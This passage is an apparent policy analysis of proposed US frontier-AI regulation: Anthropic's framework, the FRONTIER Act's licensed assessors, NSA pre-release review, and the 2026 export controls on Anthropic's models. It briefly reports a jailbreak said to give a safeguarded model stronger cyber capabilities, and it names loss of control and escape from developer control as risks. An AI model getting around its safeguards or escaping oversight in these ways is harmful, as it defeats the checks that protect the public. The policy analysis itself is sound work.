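The Certification Basis is harder to copy from aviation. One FAA rule requires two-engine aircraft to be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent at a certain point after take-off, which engineers can measure. *Certified Safe* recommends similarly specific and demonstrable requirements that together cover all the important risks. It does not list them, and suggests that early versions may have to rely more on general principles. The scheme therefore shows when to test a model, but not how to know that the tests cover the right dangers, the problem that most concerned Carpenter and Ezell.

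The proposal also repeats some of the FAA's weaknesses. The agency would decide how closely to supervise a project based partly on the developer's maturity and experience with the process, which would favour established companies. To reduce the need for government experts, it might pass much of the work to applicants and use automated tests from "more trusted developers". The FAA similarly relied on a trusted manufacturer when it let Boeing employees make safety findings on its behalf.

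*Certified Safe* says that American commercial aviation has had only two deaths since 2010, and treats this as evidence that the FAA's system works. The record is impressive, but it excludes the two 737 MAX crashes, which happened on foreign airlines. Deaths on American airlines are too narrow a measure of the system because the FAA's approval of an aircraft affects passengers around the world.

*Certified Safe* says subsidies could easily solve the burden on small companies, partly because few of them would train a model above the threshold. Its own forecast casts doubt on this. It estimates that a model with the capabilities associated with the threshold cost more than $150 million to train in 2024, but would cost $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. Part of the fall comes from cheaper computing, which would bring more small companies over a fixed threshold. The rest comes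 from better algorithms, which would let companies build equally capable models while staying below it.

If the forecast is right, raising the threshold to spare small companies would miss more capable models, and lowering it to cover those models might require hundreds of small developers to seek approval. *Certified Safe* describes this as a serious problem and suggests lighter requirements for less risky models. Subsidies could still help while only a few companies can reach the frontier, but they would not be enough once many could build dangerous models cheaply.

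### The retreat from licensing

According to *Certified Safe*, the only federal rules specifically for frontier models by August 2024 were reporting requirements, and no existing model was large enough to fall under them. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 for a hearing mainly about competition with China, he warned that ill-considered regulation could slow American AI (Fortune, 2025). He was not rejecting all safety rules, but his warning makes it less likely that OpenAI was still seeking a licence to protect itself from rivals. By 2026 lawmakers were considering bills that relied on outside assessors or on government review of models before release.

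## Outside assessors for AI models

By 2026 the leading proposals in the United States relied on private assessors, who would examine an AI developer's safety work and report to the government and the public. Under the main House bill, assessors of the largest developers would need a federal licence, but developers would not need approval for an ordinary release. Such a law could hardly exclude competitors the way the CAB did. The greater dangers are that developers will hire lenient assessors and that too few assessors will qualify to serve newcomers.

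### Anthropic's proposal and the comparison with aircraft

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs in an essay called *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wanted regulation modelled on agencies like the FAA, with compulsory testing and government power to block or reverse a release. Anthropic had previously supported laws that only required companies to disclose their safety work, because it thought nobody knew enough about the risks in 2023 and 2024 to write good rules. Amodei now considered the risks clear enough, chiefly because of evidence from Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview that frontier models could threaten cybersecurity.

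Anthropic (2026) published the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The proposal covers a developer whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train, if it also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The developer would test its models for four risks:

- help with biological weapons;
- offensive cyber operations;
- loss of control of AI systems;
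- automated research that could accelerate the other three.

The company would publish the results and a risk report every six months. It would also have to start engaging at least one qualified outside evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would read the unredacted report, have access to the company's most capable models and question the company about them. It would then publish a review, including any disagreement with the company's estimate of the risk.

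Anthropic set out several options for blocking dangerous models without choosing one. In the fullest option, an agency could act if the reports or the outside evaluation were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified, not independent, or given too little time or access, or if the assessments found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, forbid it to release further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To limit this power, Congress could require the agency to go to court first and bar it from relying on its own assessment of the risk.

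The comparison with the FAA is loose. An aircraft manufacturer must wait for the FAA to approve its design, but under Anthropic's framework a developer could release a model without anyone's approval. The evaluator would mainly review the company's periodic reports, and the agency would intervene when something had gone wrong.

One optional safeguard in the framework would bar the agency from favouring or disadvantaging a developer for reasons unrelated to its model's evaluations or dangerous capabilities. The agency could not reject a safe model because the market already had enough models. This safeguard goes further than the 2023 proposals in ruling out an entry licence.

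### Three tiers of developer

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on July 23. The bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft they released in June, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). It sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

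| Tier | Who belongs to it | What the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report with each new model, and notice of serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over the past 36 months | A published plan for managing catastrophic risk, an annual audit, registration and regular reports on internal use |
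| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the past 36 months | Continuous assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) |

The annual audit checks only whether the developer has substantially followed its own plan. The auditor needs relevant expertise but no licence. It cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and its pay cannot depend on the result. A developer could pass by following a weak plan, although the Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for a plan's contents.

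An IVO has to judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough. The process has six steps:

1. An organisation applies for a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It submits its proposed tests and methods and must show that it is independent of the AI industry.
2. A very large developer hires a licensed IVO and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
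3. At least every six months, the IVO reports its findings and recommended corrections to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
4. The developer has 14 days to describe its response. The IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that response is adequate.
5. The developer sends the opinion to the Under Secretary and publishes a redacted copy of the report.
6. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

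None of these steps requires a developer to wait for permission. It can publish the report on a new model the day it releases the model. A large developer must file a statement of its owners and contacts and pay a fee to operate, but the bill gives officials no power to refuse a properly completed statement.

An unfavourable opinion has little direct effect. A very large developer can be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, give it access or answer its report, but not for failing to make the IVO's recommended corrections. Later regulations might fill some of this gap, and a developer that breaks its own published plan can be fined. Otherwise, a company could receive a bad report, commit to very few changes and keep selling its model. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies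 correct weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

Under the bill, a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed in one of several ways, such as helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

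One simple way to apply the standard is to multiply the harm by its probability. Suppose a model will probably bring $40 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is

0.01 × $1,000 billion = $10 billion,

so the model passes. If the chance is 5 percent, the expected harm is $50 billion and it fails. As Carpenter and Ezell argued about approval regulation, officials often have no basis for giving an AI risk a probability. Two competent IVOs could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a developer would have good reason to look for the more optimistic one.

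How the IVO counts benefits could matter for newcomers. Suppose a challenger develops a model as useful and as risky as the one in the example, but existing models already provide most of the same benefits. If the IVO counts everything the new model does for its users, the benefits are still $40 billion. If it counts only what the new model adds to existing models, the benefits might be $5 billion, which is less than the expected harm. The challenger would then fail, while the earlier developer would pass with an equally safe model.

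This would bring back something close to the old test of public need. The FDA's population test for e-cigarettes similarly depends partly on what smokers can already buy. The bill refers to the benefits of the model, which more naturally means all of them, and the regulations could easily settle the question. The answer makes little difference for now because failing the test doesn't stop a release, but it would become important if Congress made an IVO's opinion binding.

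### Emergency orders

The government can stop a frontier model only when the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce may then suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. This power covers developers in all three tiers, including those too small to need an audit.

A provisional order can be based on a preliminary judgement and lasts up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and show adequate evidence for the order. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time. A developer that violates an order faces fines of up to $10 million a day, and individuals who willfully violate one face up to ten years in prison.

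The two periods total 135 days, which could ruin a company with only one model, while an established developer could keep selling its other models. The hearing and the burden of proof give the company some protection. But except for constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, so a newcomer could lose several weeks of sales to a mistaken order before a judge reviews it.

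The bill also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This protects developers from improvised bans. But if AI companies gained too much influence over the Secretary, no other official could act in the Secretary's place. The Department of Commerce exists partly to promote American business, so it would have to both promote and regulate the AI industry, as the FAA did with aviation before 1996.

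### The six questions

| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Must the applicant prove need? | No, unless assessors count only the benefits a model adds to existing ones | No |
| Does the regulator limit the number of developers? | No | No |
| May rivals oppose an application? | There is no application to oppose, though anyone may report a safety incident | There is no application to oppose |
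| Does the regulator control prices or output? | No, but an emergency order can suspend a model | No, but an agency might forbid further releases |
| How heavy is the fixed cost for a small firm? | Reports only, until it passes both size thresholds for a large developer | None until it passes a size threshold |
| Who makes the technical judgement, and who pays them? | An auditor or licensed IVO that the developer hires | An evaluator that the developer engages, perhaps with government or pooled funding |

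Neither proposal has the features of an entry licence. The licence for IVOs also lacks them, because the Under Secretary would examine an applicant's independence and methods, not whether the market needs another assessor. The last two rows cover the possible harm to competition.

### Assessors whom the developer hires

Unlike the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, an IVO must be a separate organisation, and it must send its report to the government and the developer at the same time. This independence is a clear improvement on aircraft delegation. But an IVO would have less power than Boeing's representatives, because it cannot delay a release the way they could delay a certificate by refusing to sign.

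It would still depend on a few customers for its income. Let F be the future fees an assessor expects from one developer, and let L be the value of its licence, meaning the future fees from all its clients. Let q be the chance that a strict report will make the developer go elsewhere, and r the chance that an unduly lenient one will cost the assessor its licence. Leniency pays if

qF > rL.

Suppose q is 0.2 and r is 0.05. An assessor with one client has L = F, so its gain from leniency, 0.2F, is four times its risk of 0.05F. With five equal clients, L = 5F, and the risk of 0.25F is greater than the gain of 0.2F. Few companies will have earned $5 billion and spent $10 billion in three years, so assessors with five top-tier clients may be rare.

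Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules can stop an assessor from owning shares in the developer or being paid only for a favourable report, but they don't remove this pressure, because the assessor can still lose the client. The bill leaves most such rules for IVOs to later regulations, which must also make IVOs report where their money comes from. It doesn't stop a developer from replacing an assessor after a harsh report, although the developer could not withdraw a report that the government already had.

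If assessors are assigned at random and the developer cannot dismiss them, q falls to almost zero. Anthropic suggests that an agency could rate evaluators on the rigour of their work and assign the best ones at random, especially when the stakes are high. The House bill has no such provision. Random assignment works only if there are several good assessors to draw from, and it may send a specialist in biological weapons to a developer whose main problem is cybersecurity.

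Pooled funding would collect money from the whole industry, so an assessor's income would not depend on the company it was examining. But if the biggest developers negotiated the fund's budget, they could gain the kind of influence that the AI Now Institute sees in the FDA's fees. Pooled funding and random assignment work best together, because a developer that pays its assessor directly may offer it other work even if it cannot choose the assessor.

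The bill relies most on the threat of losing the licence. The Under Secretary must revoke it if, among other things, the IVO seriously departs from its approved methods, loses its independence or verifies models whose risks turn out not to be under control. An IVO can defend itself on the last ground by showing that it found the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer did not make, so it has a good reason to put the problems it finds in writing.

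Fathom argues that the government can revoke a licence when an assessor's work fails in practice. That threat is only a weak deterrent to leniency when the failures are rare disasters. If a lenient assessor's mistakes have a 2 percent chance each year of causing a visible catastrophe, the chance of no catastrophe in ten years is 0.98^10, or about 82 percent. A more promising provision lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to check earlier findings. This resembles having a second laboratory test a toy for lead, though AI safeguards are harder to test.

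Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill makes a licensed IVO immune from claims over catastrophic harm unless its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without this immunity, there may be no willing assessors, since none could pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

Assessors also need honest information from the developer's staff, who may be afraid to report problems, as some of Boeing's representatives were. Anthropic's framework would protect employees who report safety problems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June discussion draft also included whistleblower protections, but the July text of the FRONTIER Act has none.

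### Whether a shortage of assessors would keep companies out

Anthropic admits that a mature field of independent evaluators does not yet exist. Anyone who understands frontier models well enough to judge them has probably worked for a developer or could earn more at one. A strict independence rule would exclude some of these people, and a loose one would let in assessors with close ties to the industry.

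A shortage of assessors could harm competition by limiting the number of developers, even though the law sets no limit. Suppose nine companies need an assessor and the licensed assessors can handle only seven. Because assessments are continuous, the established companies would keep their places and the other two would have to wait. No official would have refused them, but the effect would be similar to a fixed number of licences.

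The FRONTIER Act reduces this danger. Only developers in the top tier need an IVO, and their duty to hire one begins no earlier than a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO with room for a client. A developer that still can't find one risks a fine but doesn't need permission to operate. At the maximum of $1 million a day, fines for a 180-day wait would total $180 million, or 1.8 percent of the $10 billion that the company must have spent to enter this tier. A court could also order the company to comply, and it's unclear what a judge would require if no assessor were available.

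The condition about room for a client applies only once, so a company that reaches the top tier later must hire an IVO within 90 days, even if all of them are full. Congress could fix this weakness by suspending the duty whenever no licensed IVO can accept the work.

The bill would also have the Government Accountability Office report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and independence, and any barriers to new ones. The first report would be due within a year of enactment, probably before any developer needed an IVO, so Congress would have some warning of a shortage. But the report alone would not change anyone's duties.

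A shortage of evaluators could do more harm under Anthropic's framework, which would require an outside evaluator within six months of enactment, whether or not enough existed by then. If Congress adopted the fullest blocking option, the agency could forbid further releases by a company without a completed evaluation, and the wait for one could keep a challenger's next model off the market. Anthropic suggests funding new evaluators and starting with lighter enforcement until there are more of them. This is sensible, and Congress would be unwise to start with the fullest blocking option.

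Having few assessors also makes the threat of losing a licence less credible. The Under Secretary would hesitate to revoke the licence of one of only two IVOs if that left several developers with nobody to assess them. Scarcity does make a licence worth more, which in theory gives its holder more reason to behave well. But having more assessors would help both newcomers and the government.

### When a challenger crosses a threshold

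Suppose a start-up trains its first model above 10^26 operations. Over three years it spends $100 million, $300 million and $700 million on AI, a total of $1.1 billion, and takes in $80 million in revenue. This makes it a large developer, and within 90 days it has to publish its plan for managing catastrophic risk, hire an auditor and register.

The cost is unlikely to stop the challenger. If the plan, the audit and the extra staff cost $7 million a year (an invented figure), that is 1 percent of its latest annual spending. The deadline may be a bigger problem. Companies already above the threshold when the law passes would have a year to prepare, while a later challenger would have 90 days. It should be able to anticipate crossing the threshold, because the threshold applies to a three-year total. But the bill counts affiliated companies together, so a takeover could move a start-up into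 a higher tier almost at once.

The company would have to exceed both of the top tier's thresholds to enter it. By then it could afford an IVO, though it might not find one. This design is much better for competition than a flat requirement on everyone who trains a model, and it answers most of the claim that the bill would protect the leaders from small rivals. The bill's effect on a small company that slightly retrains someone else's large model is less clear. The bill counts the original training together with later changes, so the company might become a frontier developer, though it would only have to submit reports.

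The size thresholds protect some challengers that are not small. A company that spent $12 billion in three years and earned $1 billion would not need an IVO. If it earned only $40 million, it would not even need an audit, even if it had one of the world's most capable models and used it internally. A model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's sales. Anthropic avoids this problem by covering a developer that exceeds either its revenue threshold or its spending threshold. The House bill could do the same with a spending threshold too high for small firms to reach.

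Anthropic's thresholds are less favorable to challengers in another respect. The bill's top tier starts at an average of about $1.7 billion in revenue and $3.3 billion in spending a year. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds are about 30 percent of those amounts, and its computing threshold is a tenth of the bill's. A company trying to catch up with Anthropic would need an outside evaluator much earlier than it would need an IVO under the bill, though the bill might require a narrower audit even sooner. Anthropic would have something to gain from this, but that alone does not prove capture. There is a good safety reason to cover such companies, and the framework would bind Anthropic too.

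The bill's thresholds can also become too lenient. The Under Secretary must review them at least every two years but may only raise them. If dangerous models come to need less computation, as *Certified Safe* forecast, only Congress could bring those below 10^26 operations under the law. Anthropic also expects the computation needed to fall, and suggests eventually adding a threshold based on what a model can do. That would be better for safety, but it would cover smaller companies that the bill exempts.

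A regulator under industry pressure could raise the thresholds until hardly any company needed an IVO. The bill tells the Under Secretary to keep covering developers whose work presents catastrophic risk, so a court might overturn such a decision. Still, the regulator can change coverage only in the direction that regulated companies would prefer, which makes corrosive capture easier than entry-barrier capture.

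### State laws and the November revision

The July bill would have barred states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the laws the bill targeted, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Amodei describes all three as transparency laws, and Anthropic supported them. Anthropic's framework would let Congress override state law only with a federal system at least as strong as the framework's strictest measures, and only for the specific functions that system took over.

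Trahan published a revised summary on November 19. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the revision would make the federal rules a minimum, so states could keep more protective laws, and that she had not released the full text by November 29. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him once Democrats control the House in January 2027.

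The revision could matter more to small developers than to large ones. The July text would have shielded every AI developer from new state duties in these areas, including companies too small to have any duties under the federal law. If states may go further, one could require audits from a company that Congress deliberately exempted. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued at a December panel that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His industry wants a single national standard, but the point is sound, because each different audit law would add another fixed cost. States could avoid most of the problem by copying the federal size thresholds and accepting the same audit report.

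## Government review of AI models before release

In June 2026 the Trump administration announced a voluntary system for testing frontier models before release. Ten days later it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models already in use. The administration had not published a safety standard that the models failed to meet. Members of Congress have since proposed laws that would let officials block a release. None of the reported terms would limit the number of developers, but an official who can stop a model without a published standard can favour or punish a single company.

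### The voluntary order of June 2

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that Donald Trump signed on June 2, mainly concerns the use of AI to attack and defend computer systems. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a review with these steps:

1. The agencies develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations.
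2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects secret government systems, consults other officials and decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building will count.
4. It may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
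5. The developer and the government may together select the partners who get early access.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. The order does not say what should happen if tests show a model is dangerous. It states that this part does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Two standard clauses at the end of the order limit that promise's value to developers. The order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A company could therefore complete the voluntary review and still face a government order under another law.

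According to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), the White House had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. Officials described their aims differently. Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to Trump, said the administration was considering whether advanced models should be released only after they had been "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* interprets a response by Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, as a partial retreat from Hassett's position. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but notes that it sets up a significant government system for reviewing models.

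### How Anthropic's models left the market and returned

Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most capable model, and Fable 5 was a version with extra safeguards for public use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received an export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut off both models for everyone because the directive took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. A company that already verified its customers' nationality might have been able to keep serving Americans.

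The letter cited national security but gave no details. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amazon had told the government about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that supposedly gave Fable the capabilities of Mythos. According to RANE's *U.S. Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), Amazon's report made the White House worry about China's access to the technology. If officials believed foreign intelligence services could use Fable to break into American systems, they had a serious reason to act quickly.

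Anthropic disputed the danger. It understood the jailbreak to be essentially a request for Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. This had revealed a few minor, known weaknesses, which Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The American government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped Anthropic test the safeguards for thousands of hours before release, and none had found a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of cyberattack. Anthropic argued that if the government made every developer withdraw models over narrow jailbreaks, almost all new releases would stop.

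On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day. Frenkel and Swanson report in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* that, under the terms of his letter, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

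*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic had added safeguards against the risk Amazon's researchers identified. This suggests there was something to fix, though a company losing sales every day might also accept safeguards it considered unnecessary. The public cannot easily judge which explanation is right, because the government did not publish the technical evidence behind its decision.

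### The claim that this was licensing in disguise

The Cato Institute called the result "a licensing system in disguise". It argued that nobody outside the process knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. The industry had no reason to expect export controls, and Anthropic had to negotiate privately to end them. Cato also opposes FDA-style approval but considered this arrangement worse in some respects, because an established process at least requires technical grounds and allows some oversight and appeal.

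Official statements support part of this argument. Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic would no longer need a licence to export the models or transfer them within the country, and he wrote publicly that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable. The government therefore required permission for 18 days, even though the June 2 order had not created that requirement.

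Cato also concluded that companies refusing the voluntary tests would probably face retaliation. The Fable case is weak evidence for that, because Anthropic had let the government test the model and still received an order later. A better example of pressure is the White House's request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed to a limited release but objected to making the process permanent. OpenAI could refuse a request more easily than an order, but after June 12 it knew that officials were willing to use export controls.

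The administration presented its actions as cooperation. Wiles said the shared priority was to get the best technology "deployed as quickly and safely as possible". Lutnick credited Anthropic with taking steps to address the risks. These explanations are consistent with a genuine security concern, but they describe an agreement with one company. Another developer could not learn from them what it must do to avoid the same treatment.

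### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. It would replace the voluntary review with a compulsory one. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, describes the procedure:

1. The Department of Commerce writes the regulations for "covered foundation models" with the Department of Defense, the NSA and other officials.
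2. Before the first release of such a model, or a release after substantial changes, the developer gives the NSA access to it. The developer also supplies information about training, safety tests and release plans.
3. The NSA examines whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.
4. It has 30 days and may take another 30.
5. The developer may generally release the model only if it carries out the NSA's recommendations. If the government misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway.

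This is close to approval regulation, with the NSA in the FDA's role. Much depends on whether Commerce's regulations specify how dangerous a capability must be or leave the NSA to decide case by case.

As with drugs, delay would hurt a small developer more than a large one. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* notes that AI models often last only 10 to 15 months. Suppose a new model would earn $2 million a day for 300 days before better models replaced it. A 60-day delay would cost a start-up with no other product $120 million, a fifth of its revenue. An established company whose older model earns $1.5 million a day during the wait would lose only $30 million. Either company could lose less if the regulations let it submit the model while finishing its own tests.

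The deadline limits this damage, as the deadline in the 1938 drug law did. But with such a deadline, a shortage of government reviewers makes the public less safe. If the NSA can complete five reviews in 60 days and developers submit eight models, three can go on sale without a completed review. A shortage of private assessors could instead keep newcomers waiting.

Repeated reviews of modified models would add to the NSA's workload. Officials short of time might also issue broad, cautious recommendations to meet the deadline. A developer that wanted a weaker system could lobby for a small review budget or a long list of modifications that need review, without changing the safety standard. If the lobbying succeeded, it would be corrosive capture, but it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary underfunding.

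### Who could block a model, and on what finding

In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, relays that developers could challenge a decision in federal court and would have a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, had published no text and had not settled how much power the government should have. They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Cruz said the talks concerned biological and nuclear threats.

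"Unsafe" is a much broader ground for blocking a model than the "imminent catastrophic risk" that the FRONTIER Act requires for an emergency order. The difference matters most for a model that might slightly increase the chance of a distant disaster, because officials could call the model unsafe but not an imminent danger.

Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, has a framework that would require developers to report serious incidents promptly, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). These incidents include loss of control over AI agents, dangerous cyber capabilities and failures of critical safeguards. The reports could give officials the evidence they need to act, but a reporting duty does not itself authorise anyone to block a model or specify what officials must find before blocking one. It also requires no application or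 proof of need, and does not limit the number of developers. Developers would pay for monitoring and reporting, and their own staff would initially judge which incidents are serious.

The table compares the other measures. "Not mentioned" refers to the terms described above.

| Question | June 2 order | Export controls on Anthropic | American AI Security Act | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
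| Must the applicant prove need? | No | No | No, the review concerns dangerous capabilities | No, the power concerns unsafe models |
| Does the regulator limit the number of developers? | No | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| May rivals oppose an application? | No procedure for it | No procedure, but another company's report reportedly led to the order | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Does the regulator control prices or output? | Not prices, but officials may help select early users | Not prices, but officials decided who could use the models | Not prices, but recommendations could restrict a release | Not prices, but officials could block a model |
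| How heavy is the fixed cost for a small firm? | None unless it takes part | A sudden loss of sales and the cost of checking nationality | Documents, repeated reviews and possible delays | Depends on the final duties; only the most advanced models count |
| Who makes the technical judgement, and who pays them? | The NSA director and other officials, paid by the government | The Department of Commerce, after a report from Amazon | NSA staff, paid by the government | Not settled |

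### Favour and punishment without a published standard

A system can treat one company unfairly even if the answers to the six questions are reassuring. Officials can approve one developer's model in a week and hold another's for months, even when the number of permits is unlimited. If they don't have to explain what each model must achieve, neither the developer nor a court can easily show that the difference was unjustified.

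Anthropic had particular reason to worry about this. In March, after tense talks about military uses of its AI, the Pentagon labelled the company an unacceptable supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The export controls followed three months later. The timing makes it reasonable to suspect retaliation but doesn't prove it. The Amazon report offers another explanation, the government lifted the controls fairly quickly, and officials also asked OpenAI to restrict a model. Proof would require something like internal messages, or evidence that officials knew of similar jailbreaks in other companies' models and ignored them.

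The possibility of punishment can influence companies even if officials never intend it. Suppose that losing access to the market for 18 days would cost a developer $180 million. If its managers believe that publicly criticising the administration would raise the chance of such an order from 5 to 15 percent, the expected cost of speaking is

(0.15 − 0.05) × 180 = $18 million.

They may decide to stay silent or accept a military contract on worse terms. Under a published safety standard, spending the same money on better safeguards would do more to protect the company.

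Officials can also use their discretion to favour particular companies. Under the June order, they can help choose which partners see a powerful model first. Early access could help one bank find weaknesses in its software while a competing bank waits. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. It is easy to defend choosing hospitals and electricity companies because attacks on them would be especially harmful, but hard to defend choosing companies because officials like or trust them.

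The Department of Commerce already faces concerns about favouritism in other decisions. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his handling of Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply China with restricted chips. The department says it followed proper procedure. The investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing, but clear written grounds for each decision would make such accusations easier to test.

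The risk that an official punishes a developer for political reasons only partly overlaps with regulatory capture, because the official may not be serving any company. If a rival persuaded the official to act, the order would be much closer to entry-barrier capture, though aimed at one competitor. When the government gives no reasons, outsiders cannot tell either case from a sincere security decision.

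The government has good reason to keep some of the tests secret. If they were public, attackers could learn which weaknesses it can detect, and developers could train a model to pass particular questions without making it safer. But officials could publish the level of danger that justifies a refusal, the deadline and the appeal process while keeping the test questions classified. The June order only requires them to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

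Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Cato also wants Congress to set limits, though it prefers much lighter regulation. The Senate draft would let developers go to court, which would help, but a case could easily last longer than the few months in which a model is most valuable. Written reasons and a short deadline for the first decision would therefore protect a small developer more than a right to sue alone.

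### Whether officials would resist developers better than private assessors

The best argument for a government reviewer is that the developer neither hires nor pays it, unlike the private assessors in the FRONTIER Act. Gottheimer argues instead that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. Testers who know which systems foreign hackers are trying to enter can design more realistic tests than those who must rely on public information.

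Gottheimer also doubts that voluntary cooperation will last. He said that after Anthropic announced Mythos, it was clear that responsible developers would work with the government, but "we cannot trust that that will always be the norm" (Gottheimer, in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*). This doubt is a stronger reason for compulsory access than for a government veto. Congress could require a developer to open its model to both the NSA and a private assessor without letting either decide whether the model is released.

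Expertise is a harder problem for the government. Reviewers with security clearances may not understand the newest models, and AI companies can usually pay specialists more than the government can. Despite its long experience with aircraft, the FAA had too few engineers to supervise Boeing closely. The NSA's strengths are more obvious in cybersecurity than in biological weapons, so it would probably need help from other agencies.

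Private assessors are also short of experts, and a clearance requirement would make the shortage worse. But they can recruit abroad and specialise in one danger. The government could use these specialists and still make the final decision if it employed enough experts to notice a poor assessment.

Political pressure may be the strongest argument against relying only on officials. The executive order has the NSA act under the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the head of the Pentagon. If the NSA had reviewed Fable in June, the reviewers would have worked for the department that Anthropic was suing. They might have judged the model entirely on its merits, but few outsiders could have checked a classified report.

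Pressure could also make the reviewer more lenient. The order aims to speed up the use of AI and strengthen American dominance in it, and the president might want a favoured company's model on the market quickly. The NSA might also value a model's offensive abilities for its own work. A private assessor doesn't answer to the president and can publish its findings, although a developer may be able to replace it.

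Government reviewers are probably better at resisting commercial pressure from a developer, and private reviewers at resisting pressure from an administration. If both were used and had to explain their disagreements in writing, undue influence would be easier to detect. The public part of those explanations could omit details that would help attackers.

### Congress after the November elections

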